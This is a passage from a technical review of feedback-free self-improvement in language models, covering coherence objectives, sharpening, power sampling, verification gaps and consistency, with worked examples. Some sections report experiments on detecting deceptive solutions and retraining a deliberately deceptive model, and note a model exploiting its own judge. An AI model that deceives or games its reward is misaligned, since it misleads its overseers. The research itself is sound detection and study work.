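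Even with a fixed prior, constant answers can score higher than correct ones, because language models readily continue a pattern in their prompt. Suppose that after five answers of 7, the pretrained model gives a probability of 0.95 to each further 7. The first five answers lower the coherence by 33 bits and the other 95 by only 7, so answering 7 throughout now has a coherence of −40, better than the correct assignment's −100. This is why ICM needed its consistency rules on Alpaca, even with a fixed Llama model. On TruthfulQA the search rarely settled on a single label without them, perhaps because true answers there help to predict one another. In the example with the 7s, if earlier right answers raised the probability of each later one to 0.8, the correct assignment would have a coherence of about −33, better than that of the constant answers.

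## What has been proved and shown about the coherence objective?

In the last of those examples, a hundred correct answers had a coherence of about −33 bits and a hundred 7s had −40. Without the minus signs, these figures are the sizes of the compressed answers, because arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, stores anything that has probability p under a model in about −log₂ p bits. The most coherent assignment of answers is therefore the one with the shortest description. Qiu and colleagues use this to connect coherence to an established theory of why simple explanations tend to hold up on new data.

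### Why a short description helps

Because probabilities sum to one, at most 2ᵇ assignments can have descriptions of b bits or fewer. Suppose we have gold labels for 20 yes-or-no questions drawn at random from a large dataset. An assignment that is right on only half of the dataset has about a one in a million chance of matching all 20 labels. At most 1,024 assignments have descriptions of 10 bits or fewer, so the chance that any half-right assignment among them matches all 20 is at most about 0.1%. At 30 bits the limit rises to about a billion assignments, and roughly a thousand half-right ones could match by luck.

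Qiu and colleagues turn this into a bound. Let L be the description length of an assignment in bits (its coherence without the minus sign) and N the number of questions with gold labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, every assignment satisfies:

|accuracy on all questions − accuracy on labelled questions| ≤ √[(2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

Now choose the assignment with the highest labelled accuracy minus the right-hand side, which acts as a penalty on long descriptions. If the true assignment has description length L*, Proposition 5.4 guarantees that the accuracy of the chosen one is at least:

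1 − √[(4L* + 2 log₂ e + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N]

With L* = 100, N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the fraction is (400 + 2.9 + 8.6)/10,000, or 0.041. Its square root is 0.20, so the guarantee is about 80%. Other values give:

| Gold labels | True answers take 100 bits | True answers take 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36% | no guarantee |
| 10,000 | 80% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 94% | 80% |

The proposition's bound is looser than necessary because it subtracts the penalty twice. Subtracting it once is enough, since the chosen assignment's real accuracy is at least its penalised score, which is at least the true assignment's penalised score. This raises the bound from 37% to 68%.

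The published guarantee is above zero only if L*, the number of bits needed to encode the true answers, is less than about a quarter of N, the number of labels. If there were as many labels as questions, each true answer could take at most about 0.25 bits on average, which corresponds to a probability of about 84%. Extra unlabelled questions make this condition harder to satisfy because they increase L* but not N. A method without external feedback has no labels, so the bound gives no guarantee for it.

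### The theorem about priors

Description length depends on the prior, and Theorem 5.5 concerns which prior to use. It states that, among methods that penalise description length, the highest guaranteed accuracy in the worst case comes from the prior closest to the distribution that generated the true answers. Let P be the prior and Q any distribution over answer assignments. With probability at least 1 − δ, for very small δ:

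accuracy ≥ E_Q[accuracy] − √[2 log₂(1/δ) / N] − √[(2 + o(1)) / (N log₂(1/δ))] × (H(Q) + KL(Q ‖ P))

E_Q[accuracy] is the average accuracy of assignments drawn from Q, H(Q) is the entropy of Q, and o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero along with δ. Only the KL term depends on the prior. If Q is the distribution of true answers, the bound is highest when P is as close to it as possible. (The published theorem has a plus sign in front of H(Q), but the identity used in its proof gives a minus sign. The error makes the guarantee look stronger than it is, but doesn't affect which prior is best.)

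Qiu and colleagues conclude that a pretrained model is the natural choice of prior, since it has learned from the largest available sample. This is an assumption, because the theorem needs a prior close to the distribution of correct answers, and pretraining brings a model close to the distribution of what people write.

"Very small δ" is a demanding condition because log₂(1/δ) must be much larger than the description length. If the true answers take 100 bits, we might set log₂(1/δ) to 1,000, which allows a failure chance of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. With 10,000 labels, the second term weakens the guarantee by 45 percentage points whatever the prior is, and the term that contains the prior weakens it by about 4.5. The ratio of the prior's term to the second term is always the description length divided by log₂(1/δ), which the theorem assumes to be small. So the theorem identifies the best prior only when the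 prior makes little difference to the guarantee.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a method that maximises a lower bound on accuracy need not be the most accurate. One could subtract any non-negative term from a valid bound, get another valid bound, and call whichever method maximises it optimal. A method can also be the best in the worst case but do worse than others on ordinary problems. The researchers did not compare coherence with other regularisers (penalties meant to prevent overfitting), such as penalties on entropy or KL divergence from a reference model, and they call this comparison the most important next step.

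### The conjecture about coherence alone

The bound and the theorem are about a method that combines coherence with accuracy on labelled questions. The feedback-free methods leave out the labels. To explain why that might still work, Qiu and colleagues treat the pretraining data as the labelled questions. Let B be the answers the model has already learned and A the answers it has to choose. By the chain rule:

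log P(A | B) + log P(B) = log P(A) + log P(B | A)

The known answers B are fixed, so by the chain rule, choosing A to be coherent under the trained model, log P(A | B), is the same as choosing an A that has a short description and predicts B well.

Conjecture 5.9 goes further. It proposes that maximising coherence alone becomes equivalent to the combined method when the number of new questions is about:

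n_A ≈ ¼ × (c_B² / c_A) × (1/e²) × n_B

Here n_B is the number of known answers, and e is the error rate on the known questions. c_B is the average number of bits needed to encode a known answer given the new answers, and c_A is the average number needed to encode a new answer without the known ones. With n_B = 10,000, c_B = 0.5, c_A = 1 and e = 0.2, the formula gives 15,625 new questions.

The argument for this conjecture is heuristic. It assumes that a model's total loss is proportional to the number of questions it gets wrong, and that averages converge as the number of questions grows. Qiu and colleagues prove neither assumption, and they say that nothing else in their paper depends on the conjecture. But only the conjecture connects their guarantee to the search they ran, which uses no labels.

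### Forty rounds on school mathematics

The main experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on GSM8K. Each run took 100 questions and went through 40 rounds of the approximate Gibbs sampling that resamples many answers at once, with the kept answers as examples in the prompt. Qiu and colleagues repeated this with 100 random seeds for each share of answers kept:

| Share of answers kept | Start | After 40 rounds | Average of each run's best round |
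|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 24.9% | 35.6% | 45.9% |
| 45% | 24.9% | 33.6% | 41.6% |
| 65% | 24.9% | 31.9% | 38.4% |
| 85% | 24.9% | 27.7% | 34.6% |

Most of the apparent fall in the first row, where accuracy seems to rise by 21 points and then lose half of that gain, is probably an artefact. The last column averages each run's best score from 40 noisy rounds, so it would exceed the final score even if accuracy had levelled off. This effect can be large. In a rerun with 25% of the answers kept, accuracy averaged over all runs peaked at 45.7% in round 30 and ended at 44.9%, while the average of the runs' separate best rounds was 56.2%.

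The rerun also ended nine points higher than the original experiment, and the paper doesn't explain why. The rerun included 200 questions that never appeared as examples in the prompts. Accuracy on these rose from about 30% to between 38% and 40% for all four shares, so the improvement carries over to new questions.

It is much less clear whether coherence caused the improvement. The results report accuracy, not coherence, and no control used unrevised answers in the prompt. Meta reports 44.4% for this model on GSM8K with different prompts, so the model, starting at 24.9%, could have improved a lot just by learning from the examples how to lay out its answer. The tests of random labels showed that examples can help a great deal even when their labels carry no information.

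The procedure also departs from the theory. Sampling only from the current prompt sometimes made the answers collapse, so each new answer was equally likely to come from the current prompt or the initial one. The convergence theorem for Gibbs sampling doesn't cover this change, which Qiu and colleagues compare to a KL penalty. Keeping 25% of the answers in each round gave the largest gain in the original experiment, although that setting is the furthest from true Gibbs sampling. The gain may have been larger only because the procedure progressed faster, since it resampled each answer about 30 times in 40 rounds, compared with 6 times when 85% were kept.

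Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026) stayed closer to the theory in *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*. They resampled one answer at a time, with the other answers in the prompt in random order, and report better results than Internal Coherence Maximization on TruthfulQA and on checking GSM8K solutions. Their baselines suggest that much of the gain comes before any resampling. When Llama-3.1-8B labelled 64 GSM8K solutions in a single pass, with its earlier labels in context, it was 75.7% accurate, compared with 53.3% when it judged each solution alone.

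A language model's predictions generally don't fit any single joint distribution, so how often such a search visits each assignment in the long run reflects a compromise among conflicting predictions. The search isn't guaranteed to visit the most coherent assignments most often.

### A weak judge and deceptive solutions

The second experiment tested whether coherence can expose false answers that a model is too weak to check. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to university-level problems from the HARDMath dataset, and also solutions that were meant to be "incorrect but convincing". Qiu and colleagues grouped them into sets of about five on related topics and scored each set with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. One score was the total log-probability of the solutions taken separately. The other was how much the solutions help to predict one another:

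pointwise mutual information = coherence − Σ log₂ P(each solution on its own)

In the sauce example, mayonnaise on both foods scores log₂(0.30/0.32²) = 1.55 bits, and mustard with ketchup scores 0.51.

The deceptive solutions had higher log-probabilities than the honest ones, so the small model would have ranked them higher if it had scored each solution separately. But their mutual information was lower. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a deceptive argument has to avoid true statements that would expose it, so it fits less well with solutions to related problems.

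This result supports only part of the theory. Coherence is the sum of the two scores, which ranked the two kinds of solution in opposite orders. The paper doesn't report which kind had the higher total, which is what coherence optimisation maximises. The comparison also favoured mutual information, because the other score was the probability of the text rather than a verdict the model gave when asked. Finally, the deception came from a prompt, and a model trained to deceive might learn to tell the same false story in every solution.

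*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026), a related paper by the same lead author, has stronger evidence that weak models can detect dishonesty this way. It scores an answer by how much the answer helps a small model predict other models' answers to the same question. The paper used these scores to retrain an eight-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made deceptive. This recovered most of the lost truthfulness, even when the scoring model had only 0.135 billion parameters.

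There is also a proof that, under certain assumptions, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no model gains by lying if the others are honest. The proof doesn't rule out coordinated lying, because if every model swapped "true" and "false", their answers would predict one another just as well.

### Base, chat and reasoning models as priors

The third experiment compared different kinds of prior. Qiu and colleagues took eight well-known models' responses to open-ended research questions and measured the coherence of the responses under Qwen3 models of different sizes. The Qwen3 models included base models, chat models trained on human preferences, and models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers. Qiu and colleagues then correlated coherence with each responding model's rating on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two responses.

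Small base, reasoning and chat models did about equally well as priors. As the priors grew, the match between coherence and ratings improved most for base models, then reasoning models, and least for chat models. Qiu and colleagues argue that this agrees with Theorem 5.5 because preference training pulls a model away from the distribution of its data.

The evidence is thin. Each correlation rests on only eight models, so it has to exceed about 0.7 to be distinguishable from zero at the 5% level. LMArena ratings measure which answers people prefer, rather than which are true. The experiment also didn't optimise anything, so it doesn't show that a base model would produce more accurate answers if it served as the prior in a search.

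### Too much coherence

Qiu and colleagues sometimes saw text become unnatural after many rounds of Gibbs sampling. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions over 2,048 rounds. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until the model described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues call this setup lightly cherry-picked, and two other setups gave less consistent results. Still, the test illustrates that coherence rewards a shared style in the same way as agreement about facts, because a shared style also makes answers easier to predict from one another.

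They expect over-optimisation from two sources. The prior may differ slightly from what people want, for example in how readable its most probable text is, and a hard search will exploit the difference. Or the unlabelled questions may come from a niche that the pretraining data barely covered, so the questions outnumber the relevant known answers. They suggest stopping earlier, using fewer questions or lowering β. Tuning any of these requires outside measurements of accuracy or readability.

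### Coherent but false

A search for coherence might find a conspiracy theory, since conspiracy theories can be internally consistent. Qiu and colleagues reply that the pretrained prior gives low coherence to beliefs that contradict the model's training data. They add that better reasoners will notice contradictions that weaker ones miss, but they leave open whether these two effects are enough to single out the truth.

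Another stated condition for success is that the true assignment must have a shorter description than the average assignment drawn from the prior. That can't be sufficient, because the search is for the shortest description. If the true assignment takes 50 bits to describe, the average assignment 80 and some false pattern 30, the condition holds but the search still favors the false pattern.

The stress tests suggest that such patterns exist in practice, since most methods' labels followed political leaning even when the prompt asked for factual accuracy. Canavan and colleagues did not test Gibbs sampling or compute the coherence of the two sets of labels. Comparing the two coherence scores would be an easy and informative test of the reply.

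Work on how models learn from contradictory text is also relevant to the coherence objective. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The score was the probability a model gave the correct solution, divided by the total it gave that solution and every error the generator could have produced. A model that only copied the frequencies in its data would score 50%.

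When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%. When the errors all followed one false rule, it scored 48.8%, or 49.3% on problems where both solutions had the same length. Models with up to three billion parameters also showed no preference against the consistent rule. In a separate test where the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the models favoured it in 72% of pairs. The models did slightly favour the truth over one false rule of a different kind, which altered only the first multiplication. Krestnikov has no explanation for this that is backed by measurements.

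These results come from tiny models and artificial data, but they suggest when the reply should hold. A pretrained prior counts against a false system if the training text contradicts the system more often than it supports it. The prior doesn't seem to count against a system that is false but consistent and common.

Qiu and colleagues see coherence optimisation as a formal version of the search for reflective equilibrium between principles and particular judgements. Earlier formal models were much simpler. For example, the model in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, by Beisbart, Betz and Brun, consists of an agent's commitments and a theory meant to systematise them. Qiu and colleagues say the moral defence of slavery failed because it was incoherent with the idea of universal human rights. But they describe that idea as a new observation from outside, and a model searching for coherence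 among its own answers receives no such observations.

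## Do other accounts explain self-improvement better?

Researchers have proposed at least four other explanations of how models improve without external feedback. They differ over what replaces that feedback: the probability of the model's own responses, its ability to judge answers, the agreement between its answers to different wordings of a question, or its consistency in general.

### Sharpening toward the most probable response

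In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang and colleagues define sharpening in terms of a self-reward, which is any response score computed only from a fixed base model. A sharpened model answers each question with the response that has the highest self-reward. Their theorems use the simplest self-reward, the log-probability of the whole response. With this reward, the model doesn't have to become certain, because greedy decoding always finds the most probable response once its probability is above 0.5. Each token in that response then also has a probability above 0.5.

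Their main result concerns the cost of getting there by sampling responses and scoring them. It depends on how rarely the base model produces its own most probable response:

coverage coefficient = average over questions of 1 / P(most probable response)

If the most probable response has probability 0.1 on half the questions and 0.01 on the other half, the coefficient is the average of 1/0.1 and 1/0.01, which is (10 + 100)/2 = 55. In the worst case, the number of samples any method needs grows at least in proportion to this coefficient. Fine-tuning on the most probable of many sampled responses comes close to this minimum. But if the most probable response has 200 tokens with probability 0.9 each, its probability is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the coefficient is over a billion. Huang and colleagues therefore also prove versions of their results that accept responses close to the most probable one.

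The theory predicts that choosing more probable responses will raise accuracy wherever those responses are more often right. Huang and colleagues drew 50 responses per question from models of up to about 14 billion parameters and from GPT-3.5, and kept the most probable one. This was more accurate than ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task, but more accurate than greedy decoding for only some. It did worst when the model was weak, or when it selected short responses because they had fewer token probabilities to multiply.

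They also tested voting, where the self-reward is the total probability of all responses that reach the same final answer. Voting usually improved performance more than picking the most probable response. The definition of sharpening also allows the model's own judgment of its answer as a self-reward. Because so many self-rewards are allowed, the general idea of sharpening rules out very little and is testable only when a specific self-reward is chosen.

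### Power sampling, a test without training

If probable responses are better, sampling them more often should be enough to improve a model. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, do this by raising the probability of every whole response to a power α, usually 4, and rescaling. This differs from lowering the temperature to 1/α, which applies the power to one token at a time.

Suppose a response can start with A or B. A has one possible continuation, and the full response has probability 0.40. B has three, each giving a full response with probability 0.20. The table shows how often each method produces the response that starts with A:

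| α | Temperature of 1/α | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 31% | 57% |
| 4 | 16% | 84% |

Lowering the temperature makes A, the most probable response, rarer because B has a higher total probability as a first token (0.60). Power sampling with α = 2 favours A, since it compares 0.40² = 0.16 for A with 3 × 0.20² = 0.12 for B. This helps when a likely first step leads to many mediocre solutions, but it hurts if the three responses starting with B are different ways of reaching the same right answer. A vote would choose that answer, while power sampling with α = 4 reaches it only 16% of the time.

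Nobody can list all possible responses, so Karan and Du use a method called Metropolis–Hastings:

1. Write the next 192 tokens.
2. Choose a random position in the text so far, and rewrite everything after it.
3. Accept the rewrite with a probability that depends on how likely the new and old versions are.
4. Repeat the second and third steps ten times, then return to the first step.

If the model writes its proposals at temperature 1, the acceptance probability is the ratio of the new text's probability to the old text's, raised to the power α − 1, or 1 if that is smaller. With α = 4, a rewrite half as probable as the original has a one in eight chance. (Karan and Du got better results by drawing the proposals at a lower temperature, which changes the formula.)

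They compared the method with GRPO training on gold labels for mathematics. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems:

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO, gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
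| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

Power sampling came within four points of gold-label training on MATH-500 for both Qwen models, which is impressive for a method that changes no weights. But lowering the temperature alone accounts for 62% to 77% of each gain in the table. The lead over GRPO on Phi's programming score also means little, because GRPO had made Phi worse than the untrained model. Power sampling generated about nine times as many tokens as a single answer, and Karan and Du did not compare it with a vote among nine answers.

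Power sampling helped much less on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports tests on AIME with Qwen3-4B-Base. On the 2025 problems, power sampling scored 13.8%, compared with 13.3% for greedy decoding. On 90 older problems, it scored 10.0%, the same as standard sampling and slightly below greedy decoding. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition roughly doubled. Models trained on their own log-probabilities showed the same weakness, because repeated text is highly probable.

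Later work has mostly reduced the compute needed for sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) targets the same distribution and runs 7 to 40 times faster with similar accuracy. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the rewriting on the few positions where the model's next-token prediction is uncertain, because the power distribution differs from the original mainly at those positions.

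Power sampling can't be used to distinguish the sharpening theory from the coherence theory, because both lead to it. In the sharpening theory, the optimum of training with log-probability as the reward and a KL penalty of weight β is the base model's distribution raised to the power 1 + 1/β, so a weight of 1/3 gives a power of 4. In the coherence theory, Gibbs sampling has the same target distribution if there is only one question and each possible answer is a whole response.

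### Judging better than producing

A model might also improve because it can recognise a good answer more easily than it can write one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the generation-verification gap:

gap = accuracy after the model filters or reweights its answers by its own verdicts − accuracy before

Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right, and the model accepts 90% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. It keeps 54 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so accuracy rises from 60% to 73%, a gap of 13 points. If it accepted 90% of both, the gap would be zero. Filtering raises accuracy as long as the model accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, even if its verdicts are less accurate than its answers. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time might accept 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Only 78% of its verdicts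 would be correct, but filtering would still raise accuracy to about 95%.

Song and colleagues show that training on the filtered answers improves the model by at least the gap, minus whatever training fails to reproduce. The account therefore predicts little improvement on tasks where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as producing it. They tested this with base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, using 128 answers per question. For the Qwen2 models, the gap on factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset was always below one point, even though the 72-billion-parameter model answered 41% of them correctly.

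Even when a check is easy, the model has to be able to carry it out. On 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles, Qwen2-72B solved 8.8%, and filtering added 17 points, but the smaller Qwen2 models gained almost nothing. On mathematics, small models also had gaps near or below zero with nearly every way of asking for a verdict. With the more reliable ways of asking, the gap relative to the remaining room for improvement grew steadily with pretraining compute.

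The gap also shrinks as the model trains on its own judgments of its answers. In Qwen1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, it fell almost to zero on GSM8K within two or three rounds. The chance that at least one of many sampled answers was correct fell too, perhaps because the models had rejected rare correct answers. Two of the models improved by more than their gap in the first round, which Song and colleagues attribute to better answer formatting.

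He et al. tested self-judgement as a reward on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding the right combination is hard, but checking it takes only arithmetic. They trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 4,000 puzzles. The model wrote a solution, then judged whether it was correct, and this judgement was the reward.

Both models reached higher accuracy than they did when the reward was average log-probability. Around step 200, the verdicts became less reliable as the model began to exploit its own judge. They then recovered, while the share of correct solutions kept rising. An instruction-tuned version of the smaller model did better still, going from just over 60% to more than 80%. This version worked with both judging prompts He and colleagues tried, while the base version worked with only one.

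The model judges its own answers here, so no information about correctness comes from outside, although He and colleagues present this as an example of external reward. The result is evidence that intrinsic rewards can avoid collapse when checking is easy. The evidence is limited because it comes from a single kind of puzzle, and because the baseline was average log-probability, one of the rewards that failed soonest in their earlier experiments. Majority voting would have been a stronger baseline.

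### Agreement across wordings

Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025), in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, use "coherence" differently from Qiu and colleagues. They call a model coherent if it gives the same distribution of answers to any two inputs that mean the same thing, such as an active sentence and its passive form. Their method uses projection to find the coherent model closest to the original. They can measure closeness by KL divergence, squared distance or another Bregman divergence.

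Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 with one wording and 0.5 with another, and the two wordings are equally common. With squared distance, the closest coherent model gives 0.7 for both. If the ideal probability is 1, the average squared error falls:

- Before: (0.1² + 0.5²)/2 = 0.13
- After: 0.3² = 0.09

The difference, 0.04, is the average squared distance that the projection moved the model. In general, Mohri and colleagues prove that:

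distance from ideal to new model ≤ distance from ideal to old model − distance from new model to old model

The guaranteed improvement is therefore largest where the model's answers to the two wordings differ most. If the model gives the same wrong answer to both, the projection changes nothing.

This theorem guarantees that the model moves closer to an ideal model, but it doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. In the example, a sampled answer is right 70% of the time on average before and after the projection. Greedy accuracy can fall. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the right one has a probability of 0.6 with one wording and 0.1 with the other. Greedy decoding is right only with the first wording. The projection changes both probabilities to 0.35, so greedy decoding is now wrong with both wordings, although the average squared error has fallen from 0.485 to 0.4225.

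The theorem assumes that the ideal model is coherent and belongs to the set of models the projection can choose from. A second theorem allows the ideal model to be slightly incoherent. With squared distance, improvement is still guaranteed if the ideal model's distance from the nearest coherent model is less than a quarter of the distance the projection moves the original model. Both theorems also assume that the set of models is convex, meaning that the average of any two models in the set is also in the set. The set of models that a neural network can represent generally isn't convex, so the theorems don't guarantee that ordinary training on paraphrases improves a model.

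Mohri and colleagues also prove that any mechanism with a similar guarantee must be a projection onto a set like the coherent one, and they call coherence a necessary principle for provable self-improvement. Their claim is limited to improvement that can be proved. In practice, majority voting often improves accuracy without comparing wordings.

The paper consists of proofs, but the earlier experiments with Co-Reward roughly test its account. Votes on rephrased questions helped Llama but made almost no difference to the Qwen models. The account could explain this if Llama's answers depended more on wording than Qwen's did, but checking this would require comparing each model's answers to the original and rephrased questions before training.

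### Is consistency almost correctness?

Liang and colleagues offer the broadest account, dividing every method into self-evaluation and self-update. In majority voting, counting the answers is the evaluation and choosing the winner is the update. In Self-Refine, the critique is the evaluation and the rewrite is the update. In debate, the agents evaluate by negotiating and update by combining their answers. The scheme helps compare methods, but it doesn't explain why any of them raises accuracy. It also includes methods whose feedback comes from a compiler or another model.

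The explanation rests on a hypothesis that Liang and colleagues call "Consistency Is (Almost) Correctness". If it holds, accuracy should rise as a model's answers become more consistent. But when a model collapses during training on majority votes, its answers keep becoming more consistent while accuracy falls, so the hypothesis does not hold in general. It may still hold before such training, although GPT-4.1's samples often agreed on wrong answers to GPQA questions.

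Liang and colleagues' own example is not encouraging either, because the most common answer was wrong at all three stages where they compared the consistency of Llama3-8B-Instruct. The example was the full-stop question, where the right answer is 5. When they left only one attention head active in a chosen layer (heads pass information between tokens), six different choices gave 0, 0, 5, 4, 4 and 4. Five ways of choosing the next token gave 4, 4, 3, 4 and 4. The five responses with written reasoning, as noted earlier, were 5, 3, 3, 3 and 3.

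They describe this as an hourglass, with the most consistency in the middle. But the token choices and the written responses both split four to one, so both have an entropy of 0.72 bits. Only the variance differs, because 5 is further from 3 than 4 is. One of the written responses was correct, but none of the token choices was.

### Which account covers which method

The table compares these accounts with the coherence objective. "Derived" means the account's definitions or proofs include the method. "Approximate" means the method fits only after a simplification, or the account classifies it without explaining its gains. The papers don't discuss every method, so some of these judgements are our own.

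| Method | Sharpening | Generation-verification gap | Agreement across wordings | Internal consistency | Coherence objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Derived | Approximate | Not covered | Approximate | Approximate |
| Self-refinement | Not covered | Approximate | Not covered | Approximate | Not covered |
| Debate | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Approximate | Derived for two advocates taking turns |
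| Intrinsic-reward training | Derived for a fixed reward, approximate for changing votes | Derived when the reward is the model's verdict, otherwise approximate | Approximate, with rephrased questions | Approximate | Not covered |
| Dataset labelling | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Approximate |

Sharpening explains voting and intrinsic-reward training better than coherence does. The coherence objective is strongest at explaining dataset labelling, because the other accounts score each question separately or compare only different wordings of the same question. The generation-verification gap explains the most about when self-refinement should work, but its definition covers only choosing among existing answers, not writing new ones.

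One existing result is hard to explain as sharpening. Training on majority votes corrected some of Qwen3-4B-Base's wrong majority answers to hard test questions, whereas sharpening the answers to each question separately would have made those wrong answers more likely.

Several further experiments could separate the accounts:

- **Conflicting answers.** Choose questions whose most probable separate answers contradict one another, like the two about 9.11 and 9.9. Sharpening would keep both answers, while a search for coherence should change at least one. Gold labels would show whether it changes the wrong one more often than chance.
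- **Many routes to one answer.** Choose problems where one answer has the most probable single solution and another has the highest total probability. If the second answer is usually right, the self-reward that matters is the one behind voting, not the probability of a whole response.
- **Facts that are hard to check.** Run voting, self-judgement and a coherence search on the same factual questions. The generation-verification gap predicts almost no gain from self-judgement. A gain from the coherence search but not from voting would suggest that related facts had helped to identify the right answers.
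- **Sensitivity to wording.** Measure how much each answer changes when the question is rephrased, then train the model to answer both wordings alike. If the account of Mohri and colleagues describes real training, the largest improvements should come on the questions where the wordings disagreed most.
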